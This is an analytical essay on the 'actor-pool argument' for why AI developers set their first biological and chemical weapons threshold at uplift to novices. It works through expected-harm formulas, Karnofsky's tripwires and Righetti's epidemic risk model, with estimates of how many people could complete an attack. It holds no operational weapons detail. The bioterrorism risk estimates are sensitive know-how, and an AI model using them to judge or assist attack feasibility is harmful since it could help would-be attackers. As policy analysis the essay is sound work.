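# The actor-pool argument for setting AI weapons thresholds at help to novices

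## What the argument says and what it is meant to justify

The actor-pool argument is that artificial intelligence could add to the danger from biological and chemical weapons by increasing the number of people able to attempt an attack. Very few people have the necessary training today, so an AI system that could substitute for that training might multiply the number of possible attackers. A system that made the few specialists somewhat better at their work would leave that number roughly unchanged.

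The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the protections each would require. For biological and chemical weapons, the first ability listed is usually significant help to people without specialist training. Companies have not explained this choice at length. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that developers had published their lists without explaining how they arrived at them. The actor-pool argument is one way to justify starting with help to novices.

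### Thresholds, uplift and attackers

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or further assessment. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a threshold describes concretely something a model might do, or help someone do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was being rewritten.) One current threshold, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

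"Help" here means uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system, compared with the other resources available to them. A model that only repeats what libraries and search engines already provide gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The amount of uplift therefore depends on which resources are included in the comparison. OpenAI measures a model against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots. Karnofsky describes an idealised experiment in which two groups have search engines and textbooks, only one has the model, and neither can consult a human expert. Uplift measured against the 2021 tools includes all the help that AI has brought since then, but the same system might add almost nothing to what people can already get from rival models. Marginal risk is the equivalent idea for society as a whole, meaning the risk an AI system adds to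 what would exist without it.

The uplift a model provides depends on who is using it, so a weapons threshold has to name an attacker as well as a weapon. A model that explains basic laboratory practice is of little use to a doctoral biologist but of real use to a computer science graduate. A model that could replace a world-leading specialist might transform a well-funded state programme, but the graduate could make little use of it. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, illustrates this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height shows how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as money, training,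 equipment and staff. Almost every actor already has some rungs. AI can add more, but an expert gains nothing from a rung that was already there, and a novice may still be several rungs short even with all the help a model can give.

A novice is someone with at most a general science or engineering degree and no specialist laboratory training. An expert has doctoral-level training or equivalent experience in a relevant laboratory field. Many people fall in between, and developers define novices slightly differently. OpenAI's definition requires a basic technical background relevant to the weapon, while Anthropic's can include people who studied some other technical subject. A lone actor is an individual or very small group that no state or organisation directs, and can be an expert.

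### The argument in five steps

The actor pool is everyone who could attempt a given kind of attack with a real chance of success.

1. The expected harm from deliberate attacks rises with the size of the actor pool. (Empirical premise.)
2. Novices are by far the largest group of people, and almost all of them are outside the pool. (Empirical premise.)
3. AI could bring many of them into it. (Empirical premise, and a forecast.)
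4. So help to novices adds more expected harm than equal help to experts. (Inference from 1 to 3.)
5. So help to novices should trigger safeguards first. (The step from harm to policy.)

Expected harm is harm weighted by its probability. It depends on the size of the pool, but also on the intent rate (the share of a group that would seriously attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year), the success rate (the share of those attempting who would complete the attack), and severity (the expected harm of an attack if someone carries it out). Premise 1 holds if at least some of the newcomers to the pool would attack and no other factor falls far enough to cancel the increase. That seems likely, but it is a claim about people and could in principle be false. Premise 2 is close to a matter of counting. Premise 3 is the one that tests of AI models can address directly.

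Step 4 does not follow from the three premises alone. If experts were far more inclined to attack than novices, or if their attacks were far worse, a small group of experts could pose more risk than a large group of novices. The step therefore also requires that any such differences be smaller than the difference in numbers.

The comparison in step 4 also assumes equal help, which real models rarely give. A model that is good at tutoring does most for people who know least, while one that is good at assisting research does most for people who already have a laboratory and know what to ask. In biology, according to CSIS's primer, AI may strengthen well-resourced laboratories and technically capable insiders. The comparison is best read as isolating the effect of the number of people, with the help per person held constant, rather than as a description of any particular model.

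Step 5 is about what a company ought to do, which facts about harm can't settle alone. Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, perhaps because the safeguards have too many drawbacks or would not work, or because preventing the worst catastrophe matters more than reducing average harm. Karnofsky gives one principle that would connect harm to policy, which is that a safeguard is worth having if the reduction in expected damage outweighs its drawbacks, including delay to beneficial uses of AI. On that principle, the case for a novice threshold depends on the safeguards' drawbacks as well as the size of the actor pool.

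### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Two older works did much to give these ideas their present form. In June 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished between AI that lets more people cause harms that others already know how to cause and AI that raises the worst harm anyone could cause.

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, tied each danger to a type of tool. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make existing knowledge easier to find and apply. They lower barriers for everyone from individuals to state programmes, but in his account they leave the ceiling of harm roughly unchanged, though he allowed that later systems able to do science by themselves might raise it. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data to help design proteins and, perhaps eventually, whole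 organisms. They mainly extend what sophisticated groups can do, and Sandbrink feared that they could enable an outbreak worse than any in nature. A schematic in the paper shows the abilities of all actors, with their total number held constant. In it, language models raise abilities across the whole range, design tools raise the top, and together they put a higher ceiling within reach of a significant number of people.

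The actor-pool argument is on the access side of this distinction, because the weapon stays the same while more people become able to use it. OpenAI associates help for novices with the same danger, that terrorist attacks with known kinds of weapon will become more likely and more frequent. A rise in the ceiling instead means greater severity, and it could happen without adding anyone to the pool.

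Sandbrink also had a practical reason for treating the two dangers differently, which bears on step 5. Controls on who may use a model suit the threat from less sophisticated attackers, who may be opportunistic and are unlikely to get past them. Skilled and well-funded attackers may already have legitimate access or be able to get around the controls, so he thought intelligence work and law enforcement were more promising against skilled groups outside government. If he was right, a developer has some reason to start with novices regardless of how many there are, because its safeguards are most likely to stop them.

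Matching each danger to a different kind of tool now works less well than distinguishing the dangers themselves. Sandbrink expected the tools to become harder to tell apart, and Anthropic now applies separate thresholds for known and novel weapons to the same general-purpose models. The distinction between the dangers is also used outside biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyberattacks that AI makes more dangerous, either by lowering the barriers to entry or by increasing the impact.

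### An AI in place of an expert adviser

The second piece of work is a pair of papers that Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Karnofsky had helped develop the ideas behind the companies' frameworks. In the later paper, he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

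The September paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, is a primer on if-then commitments. In these, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky thought such promises could appeal to people who disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive, because a developer who never built such a model would have to do little beyond testing. His worked example rests on a hypothesis very close to the actor-pool argument, that if AI could give the guidance on chemical and biological weapons that now has to come from a human specialist, far more people would be able to make and use them.

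The reasoning, set out in an appendix to the primer, begins with the claim that someone with the right expertise could produce some of these weapons with fairly modest means. Karnofsky acknowledged that experts debate this for biological weapons. The appendix then supposes that such a person could coach a relative novice from a distance, given enough back-and-forth, which researchers were still trying to test in 2024. On this account, society is protected because few people have the expertise, and fewer still both have it and would want to use it. To illustrate the scale, the primer cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people had one relevant set of skills, with the warning that others might think the figure lower. If a model could do the expert's part, any determined user would have an adviser, and the expertise would no longer be scarce.

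The appendix supports premises 2 and 3 fairly directly, but it supports premise 1 less well because it doesn't estimate how many of the newly capable people would attack. Karnofsky also said the danger depends on other defences, because even excellent advice might not be enough if key materials and technologies were sufficiently restricted.

The December paper turned the hypothesis into what Karnofsky called a tripwire capability, an ability that would trigger the "then" part of a commitment. For a "basic" weapons tripwire, he imagined an attacker with a college education and moderate time and money but no deep expertise. A model would meet this threshold if it could advise that person as effectively as a human expert and so give them a substantial chance of success. The Carnegie Endowment primer had suggested more than 10 percent as an example. A separate "advanced" tripwire concerned state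 programmes of moderate means that AI might raise to the level of top experts.

A tripwire had to correspond to a plausible threat with very high potential damage, meaning a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion, or both. It also had to call for protections that were hard to put in place, describe an ability that might arrive fairly soon, and be specific enough to guide the design of tests. Karnofsky judged that both weapons tripwires met these criteria, and he did not rank one above the other. Premise 1 calls for a calculation of how the risk of past kinds of catastrophe would change if more people could cause them. Karnofsky wrote that some researchers were studying this question, but that none of their work had yet led to an in-depth public report. The papers therefore explain why a novice threshold is worth having,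 but leave open whether it should come first.

Anthropic has since somewhat loosened its commitments about what it will do when a threshold is reached. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's February 2026 announcement, describes its original policy as an if-then commitment. Under the current version, Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing protections at the novice threshold, but it has moved its more ambitious measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

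There are two objections to the argument's emphasis on the number of people capable of an attack. The first is that few people want to commit such attacks, whatever their skill, so a much larger pool of capable people might contain hardly any more attackers. The second is that skilled people cause the worst events, so helping a few experts could add more harm than helping many novices.

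## How expected harm depends on the number of possible attackers

Writing the argument as a formula shows how much more inclined to attack, or how much more destructive, experts would have to be than novices to outweigh the novices' greater numbers.

### The formula

Start with one group of people, such as everyone in a country who holds a biology doctorate, and call its size N. Multiplying N by the intent rate, i, gives the number who would seriously attempt an attack in a given year. Multiplying that by the success rate, s, gives the expected number of completed attacks, and multiplying again by the severity, h, gives the expected harm. The total is the sum over all groups:

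Expected harm per year = sum over groups of (N × i × s × h)

Suppose a group has 1 million members, an intent rate of one in a million, a success rate of 1 percent and a severity of 10,000 deaths. It contributes 100 expected deaths a year, but these would come from about one successful attack every 100 years, which would kill 10,000 people.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for AI misuse in general. Its four factors are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The number of attempts is a separate factor because AI could both attract more attackers and let each one try more often. The formula above allows each attacker one attempt a year.

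N counts everyone in the group, including people with no chance of succeeding, so the actor pool is closer to N × s, the number who would succeed if they tried. AI enlarges the pool by raising s, and a small rise in s across a very large group can add more people than a large rise across a small group.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a simpler model to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many individuals could end it. The model has two parameters: E, the size of the pool of people or organisations able to end it, and P, the probability that a given one of them does so in a given year. E corresponds to N × s, and P to the intent rate. The chance of getting through y years without an attack is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and the median wait for the first attack is about 0.7/(E × P) years. With 10,000 capable people and a P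 of one in 10 million, the median wait is 700 years, and there is a 1 percent chance of an attack within the first ten. If the pool grows tenfold and P stays the same, the median wait falls to 70 years.

### When novice uplift matters more

If i and h stay fixed, an AI system that raises a group's success rate by Δs adds this much expected harm:

Added harm per year = N × i × Δs × h

Δs is the uplift. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) works through a hypothetical case that isolates the last two terms. OpenAI had asked 100 people to write plans for a biological attack, half using only the internet and half also using a chatbot. Walsh treated the accuracy of their answers as a stand-in for the probability of success and set the severity at 100,000 deaths. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, a difference of 1,200 per attempt. That would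 add 12 expected deaths a year if someone in the relevant group made an attempt once a century, and 12,000 if ten people tried every year.

Comparing two groups means comparing two of these products. Uplift to novices adds more harm than uplift to experts when:

Δs(novice) / Δs(expert) > (N × i × h for experts) / (N × i × h for novices)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is the harm from each percentage point of extra success among experts divided by the harm from each point among novices. If the ratio is 1/100, novice uplift does more harm than expert uplift when it is more than a hundredth as large.

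In 2026, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* gave numbers for what they called a "dumb simple model". If one person in a million would want to kill millions of people given the opportunity, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. The first group is 1,500 times the size of the second, so for both to add the same harm, the experts' gain in success multiplied by the severity of their attacks would have to be 1,500 times the novices'. If attacks by both groups were equally severe, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in novices' chance of success would add as much harm as a 15-point rise in experts'.

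That result depends on assuming that experts are as likely as everyone else to intend an attack. If they are ten times as likely, two of them are would-be attackers, and the factor falls from 1,500 to 150. If their attacks are also ten times as severe, the factor falls to 15.

| Assumption about experts | How many times larger their gain in success must be | Novice gain that matches a 15-point expert gain |
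|---|---|---|
| Same intent and severity as novices | 1,500 | 0.01 points |
| Ten times the intent | 150 | 0.1 points |
| Ten times the intent and ten times the severity | 15 | 1 point |

A factor of 15 still means more added harm through novices if the two groups gain similar amounts. But it is no longer large enough to outweigh almost any difference in gains. A model that gave experts 15 points and novices half a point would add more harm through the experts.

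The commenter's head count also overstates the number of relevant novices, because it includes children and the PhDs themselves, while the companies' thresholds concern people with some technical background. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that for every biologist with a laboratory doctorate, there are roughly 130 science and engineering graduates who could afford an attempt. If the experts are ten times as likely to intend an attack and their attacks would be ten times as severe, the novices' numerical advantage shrinks from a factor of 130 to about 1.3.

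The example's "one in a million" is the share of people disposed to attack, whereas the intent rate counts attempts per year. Converting that share to a yearly rate would shrink both groups of attackers, but it wouldn't change the ratio between them unless experts acted on the disposition more or less often than novices did.

### Total risk and marginal risk

The group that poses most of the danger today may not be the group whose danger AI increases most. For example, an expert who already has a 95 percent chance of success can gain at most 5 percentage points from AI.

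The last row of the table has two expert attackers and 300 novices. Suppose a successful novice attack causes one unit of harm and a successful expert attack causes ten. If experts succeed 60 percent of the time and novices 1 percent, experts account for 12 units of expected harm and novices for 3, so experts cause 80 percent of the total. If AI then raises the experts' success rate to 65 percent and the novices' to 5 percent, expected harm from experts rises by 1 unit, to 13, while expected harm from novices rises by 12, to 15. Novices therefore account for most of the increase, even though they caused only 20 percent of the original harm. Righetti's estimates have a similar pattern, with much of the present risk coming from experts and a large potential increase coming from novices.

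The actor-pool argument depends on experts having little room to improve with AI's help. But many biologists with doctorates would fail at an unfamiliar task, and AI could help them a good deal.

In this argument, "equal help" means an equal gain in percentage points. If AI instead raised everyone's success rate by half, the same example would give 6 extra units through experts and 1.5 through novices, because a proportional gain adds the most where the risk is already highest. The claim that equal help to novices does more harm is therefore much better supported for gains in percentage points than for proportional gains, which studies often report.

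In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. The two numbers would be consistent if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk beforehand, since multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. The forecasters may also have doubted that success in a trial would carry over fully to real attacks.

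Experts can account for most of the total despite being few, because an attack takes several steps and a disadvantage at each one compounds. If an expert has a 90 percent chance of getting through each step and a novice has a 30 percent chance, the expert is 729 times as likely as the novice to complete six steps and 2,187 times as likely to complete seven. With 1,500 novices attempting an attack for every expert, a completed attack would more likely be a novice's if it took six steps and an expert's if it took seven.

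Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found the same pattern in a fuller model, in which powerful actors are rare and the chance of completing each step rises with an actor's power. Any biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely attackers. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main constraint. An AI system that removed the hardest step could therefore make weaker actors the likely attackers fairly suddenly, while one that helped with the easier steps might change very little.

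### What happens when the assumptions fail

The simple comparison relies on five assumptions:

- Intent does not depend on skill.
- AI leaves intent unchanged.
- Attacks by novices and experts are equally severe.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- Nobody strengthens defences after the first attack.

All five are probably false to some degree, and they don't all push in the same direction.

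Intent could rise or fall with skill. People with laboratory training may be more likely to think of a biological attack and to expect it to work, and Righetti gives them an intent rate ten times that of science graduates. Sotos raises the extreme case of someone who acquires the skills in order to attack, and whose probability of attacking is therefore close to 1. Even one or two such people would outnumber the 0.2 experts in the forum example. Both possibilities favour a focus on experts. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that people with the motive rarely have the expertise, which would favour a focus on novices. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but suggests that disturbed and unskilled individuals might gain most from AI.

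Intent and skill can also be correlated within a single group, and multiplying averages ignores this. Suppose that among a million novices, ten want to attack and 10,000, or 1 percent, could succeed with an AI system's help. The formula multiplies ten by 1 percent and gives 0.1 expected attacks. The correct figure is ten if all the would-be attackers are among the capable 10,000, and zero if none of them are. People erratic enough to want mass murder may be worse than average at months of careful work, in which case a trial on ordinary volunteers would overstate the danger. They may also be unusually persistent, in which case the trial would understate the danger.

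Critics raised the same objection to the US Department of Homeland Security's risk formula, which multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence (roughly N × i, s and h). The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the formula suitable for breaking risk into parts but inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism, where the terms are not independent. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) had already warned that such formulas could misdirect spending on defences. The actor-pool argument only needs to rank two groups, which is less demanding than estimating deaths, but correlations can reverse a ranking too. A factor of 1,500 between the groups would survive most such errors, but a factor of 15 might not, and a factor of 1.3 is almost no evidence of which group poses the greater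 expected harm.

AI could also change how many people want to try. An attack that looks hopeless attracts few attempts, so raising s may raise i as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, estimates the increase in the number of attacks separately from the increase in their success. The effect is probably strongest among novices, because their prospects change most. Righetti assumes that AI would double their intent rate. If novices' intent rate doubled in the earlier example while their success rate rose from 1 to 5 percent, their expected harm would rise from 3 units to 30, instead of 15. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* goes further. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits and argues that many people would be motivated if the means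 were widely available. If so, the intent rate observed today is a poor guide to the rate once AI makes attacks easier, and the formula with fixed i understates novice uplift, perhaps by a lot.

Unequal severity mostly favours a focus on experts, because they can choose more ambitious attacks. This is partly offset because severity and success also depend on each other. Walsh points out that a more dangerous agent may be harder to acquire, which lowers the chance of success, and that a more severe or unusual disease may provoke a stronger public-health response, which lowers the harm. An expert's attack that is nominally ten times as severe might therefore cause less than ten times the expected harm.

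Dependence between attempts can greatly change the chance of at least one attack without changing the expected number. Suppose 300 novices each have a 1 percent chance of success, so the expected number of completed attacks is three. If the attempts are independent, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one. Now suppose all 300 rely on the same AI system, and there is a 1 percent chance that its advice works for everyone and a 99 percent chance that it works for no one. The expected number is still three, but the chance of any attack is only 1 percent. The real chance would lie somewhere between these two. This kind of dependence matters more for novices than for experts, who can recognise bad advice and correct it.

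Imitation raises the expected number of attacks. Righetti notes that terrorism tends to come in waves, and one well-publicised attack could inspire others. If each completed attack led to an average of 0.2 more, the total would rise by a quarter. That average is likely to be higher when more people are capable of copying an attack, so imitation strengthens the case for worrying about novices.

A defensive response would weaken the actor-pool argument. After a first attack, governments would probably restrict materials and watch for further attempts, and AI companies would tighten access to their models. If Sandbrink was right that access controls work best against less sophisticated attackers, these measures would reduce novices' chance of success more than experts'. In the extreme case, the first attack would prompt measures that prevented all later ones, and expected harm would depend on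 the probability of at least one success instead of the expected number of successes. With 300 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, that probability is already 95 percent, so having 3,000 attackers would do little except make the first attack come sooner.

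## What the numbers look like in a worked risk model

In 2024, Karnofsky found no in-depth public estimate of how much the danger would grow if more people could cause a catastrophe. A year later, the research organisation GovAI published Righetti's model, which provides such an estimate for one kind of attack. The model has a number for every term in the formula, with separate figures for experts and two groups of non-experts, so readers can check whether there are enough non-experts to outweigh the experts' greater skill and intent.

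### Six parameters

The attack is an epidemic that a lone actor starts on purpose with a known virus. Righetti allows a lone actor to be a team of up to five, and defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people in a group who could afford an attempt
- laboratory success, the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them
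- operational success, the share of those people who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police
- radicalisation, the share who would put at least a month's work into an attempt in a given year
- escalation, the chance that a released virus goes on to cause an epidemic
- damages, the number of deaths if it does

The first quantity is N in the earlier formula, and radicalisation is the intent rate. The success rate is laboratory success times operational success, and severity is escalation times damages. Righetti puts the chance of escalation at about 20 percent and the average toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million, whoever the attacker is. A completed attack therefore kills 500,000 people on average, although four out of five such attacks never become an epidemic.

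The model corrects for one kind of dependence between its factors. People who succeed at the laboratory work are probably more able or more determined than most, so they should also do better at everything else. Righetti therefore estimates operational success only for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, which raises the figure for non-experts. The model does not correct for a link between intent and skill within a group.

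### Counting the three groups

Righetti divides the world's potential lone actors into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others who could afford an attempt.

The count of biologists starts from the roughly 2,600 people a year who earn a US doctorate in one of a few relevant fields, about a quarter of all US biology doctorates. Up to 45 graduating classes are of working age, but earlier classes were smaller and old skills fade, so Righetti treats them as equivalent to 16 recent ones. About 60 percent of these people would have enough disposable wealth, and multiplying by 3.5 extends the count from the United States to the world. This gives just under 90,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

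The same method gives about 20 million STEM graduates, starting from 435,000 US STEM degrees a year. It gives about 200 million other people, starting from 4 million people in each year group and assuming that fewer of them could afford an attempt.

These totals are uncertain, with 90 percent ranges of 40,000 to 400,000 for the biologists and 10 million to 40 million for the graduates. Across those ranges, there are between 25 and 1,000 graduates for every biologist. Novices therefore outnumber experts throughout the ranges, but by how much is far less certain.

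Many of Righetti's experts have never worked with viruses, so Righetti gives experts only a 20 percent chance of laboratory success. That leaves about 30,000 who could do the work, which matches the figure Karnofsky cited from congressional testimony. Righetti sorts people by degree, so the graduates include experienced laboratory technicians, who have too much specialist training to count as novices in the usual sense.

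### The baseline and the AI scenario

The AI scenario begins with an imagined trial in which a hundred STEM graduates spend three months trying to make a virus in a laboratory. Half have the latest AI models with no refusals, and the other half have the internet and models from about 2023. The newer models raise the share who succeed by 10 percentage points. In a second test, AI helps graduates write attack plans that national-security judges rate as satisfactory on average.

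Righetti then raises graduates' laboratory success rate from 1 to 11 percent, as in the trial. A model that good would probably help experts too, so Righetti doubles their rate to 40 percent. Non-experts' intent rates also double.

| Group | People | Laboratory success, today → with AI | Operational success | Serious attempts a year per million people, today → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 65% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
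| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti keeps operational success the same in this scenario, assuming that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help with planning, but the people newly able to do the laboratory work would be less exceptional than those who can do it today.

The intent rates are the least certain inputs. Righetti drew them from past cases, other kinds of rare violence and a survey, and the range for each group spans at least two orders of magnitude.

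Running the model 100,000 times, with each input drawn from its range, gave these results:

| Result | Today (90% interval) | With AI, before safeguards (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

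A lone actor would cause an epidemic about once in 670 years today and about once in 95 years with AI. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that a model with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Righetti recommends targeted safeguards, because tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would be grave but comparable with other public-health problems.

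The pool grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because the people who join are less inclined to attack than the experts already in it. Without the assumed doubling of non-experts' intent, the risk would grow by a factor of about 4.4. This supports the first premise of the actor-pool argument, that harm rises with the size of the pool, but it also shows why pool size is a poor measure of the danger.

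Within the model, the increase is more certain than the intervals suggest. They overlap a good deal, and the top of today's range for the chance of an epidemic is above the central estimate with AI. But most of the uncertainty comes from factors that affect both columns, such as how many people would ever want to cause an epidemic and how deadly it would be. If the true intent rates are ten times lower than Righetti thinks, both columns are too high by a similar factor and their ratio hardly changes.

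The published figures for "expected deaths", 2,000 a year and 14,000 in the AI scenario, also look too low. A 0.15 percent chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 deaths a year, and the same calculation for the AI scenario gives about 26,000. The published figures are probably medians of the simulated results, whereas expected harm is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull up. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as their intervals suggest, the mean would be about four times the median in both columns. Expected deaths would then be considerably higher than published, but the increase would still be sevenfold.

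### Which group the risk comes from

Righetti does not break down the AI scenario by group, so the figures below are products of the point estimates in the table of inputs, not simulation results. They count completed attacks, whether or not an epidemic follows. The last column leaves out the assumed rise in non-experts' intent.

| Group | Completed attacks per 1,000 years, today | With AI | With AI, intent unchanged |
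|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 5.9 (76%) | 11.7 (21%) | 11.7 (34%) |
| STEM graduates | 1.6 (20%) | 34.3 (61%) | 17.2 (50%) |
| Others | 0.3 (3%) | 10.4 (18%) | 5.2 (15%) |
| All | 7.7 | 56.4 | 34.1 |

Experts account for roughly three-quarters of the attacks today. With AI, non-experts account for roughly four-fifths, or about two-thirds if their intent stays the same. For today's risk, Righetti publishes rounded annual chances of an attack by each group: 0.35 percent for experts, and 0.1 and 0.05 percent for the other two groups. Experts' share by these figures is 70 percent, close to the three-quarters given above.

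Non-experts account for an even larger share of the attacks that AI adds than of the total. Their share of the added attacks is 88 percent, or 78 percent if their intent stays the same. This holds even though the scenario gives experts more help. The experts' overall chance of completing an attack rises by 13 percentage points, from 13 to 26 percent, while the graduates' chance rises by only 2.6 points, from about 0.3 to 2.9 percent. The actor-pool argument claims only that *equal* help does more harm when it goes to novices, but here novices add more attacks even though experts get five times as much help.

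Experts' dominance today depends heavily on the assumption that they are ten times as likely as graduates to make an attempt and thirty times as likely as everyone else. If all three groups were equally likely to make an attempt, experts would supply only 20 percent of today's attacks, and non-experts would be the main source of risk even without help from AI.

The published results tables mislabel the operational rate as the share of people who "would still be caught" or stopped, giving 67 percent for experts and a lower figure for non-experts. The detailed discussion makes clear that these are success rates, and only that reading gives a pool of about the right size. A reader who took the label literally would calculate the experts' share of today's attacks as just over a third, which is too low.

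Some of the rounded inputs also differ across the tables, summary and text. Non-experts' operational success is 26 percent in most tables and 33 percent in the summary, while the text mentions raising it to 50 percent. Laboratory success for people without a STEM degree is 0.05 percent in one table and 0.1 percent in others. With any of these values, experts account for most of today's attacks (about 60 to 76 percent), and non-experts account for most attacks with AI (about 79 to 88 percent).

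### When novices overtake experts

In the model, at today's intent rates, the 20 million novice graduates would make 0.6 serious attempts a year, about 13 times the 0.045 made by the 150,000 expert biologists. A novice's attempt is now about one-fiftieth as likely to succeed as an expert's. If that ratio rose above one-thirteenth, novices would complete more attacks than experts.

If AI helped only the graduates, they would overtake the experts once their laboratory success rose from 1 percent to 3.75 percent. If AI also doubled the experts' success, as in the scenario, the graduates would need 7.5 percent. Their rate in the scenario is 11 percent, above both thresholds. Including the 200 million others, who together would make another two attempts a year, lowers the threshold further. Non-experts as a whole would overtake experts once their average attempt had 1/58 of an expert's chance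 of success, compared with less than 1/180 today.

If the intent rates are about right, a fairly modest improvement in novices' chance of success could make them the larger source of attacks. But if experts were a hundred times as likely as graduates to make an attempt, instead of ten times, a graduate would need three-quarters of an expert's chance of success, which is far higher than anything in the scenario.

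Intent and ability also reinforce each other. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their intent rate was raised, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. Testing an AI model can measure a change in laboratory success but not in intent, so an estimate based on test results alone could be much too low.

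### What other forecasters thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti looked for specialists with differing views and asked each reviewer to estimate every parameter, then give an overall judgement that could differ from the model's result.

The specialists agreed about the direction of the change but expected a smaller one. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and their median for the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold. Expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. For all eleven reviewers together, the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

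The reviewers behind these medians disagreed widely. For several parameters, one reviewer's 90 percent range did not overlap with another's. They disagreed about whether scientific training makes people more or less likely to attempt an attack, and one did not believe that AI would solve a lone actor's technical problems at all. Before making their own estimates, they had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which probably drew their answers closer to the model's. The agreement between their medians and the model is therefore some reassurance that the inputs are not eccentric, but it isn't independent confirmation.

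A larger survey avoided that problem, because its participants never saw the model. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2025 study by Williams and colleagues, reports that 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus and to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

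The survey's figures are near Righetti's but measure something different. The survey asked about larger epidemics, which should make its numbers lower, but it did not limit the cause to lone actors. Righetti suggests that laboratory accidents may explain why the survey's baseline is higher. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Righetti used other answers from the same survey to help set the model's inputs, though without having seen the survey's forecasts of overall risk.

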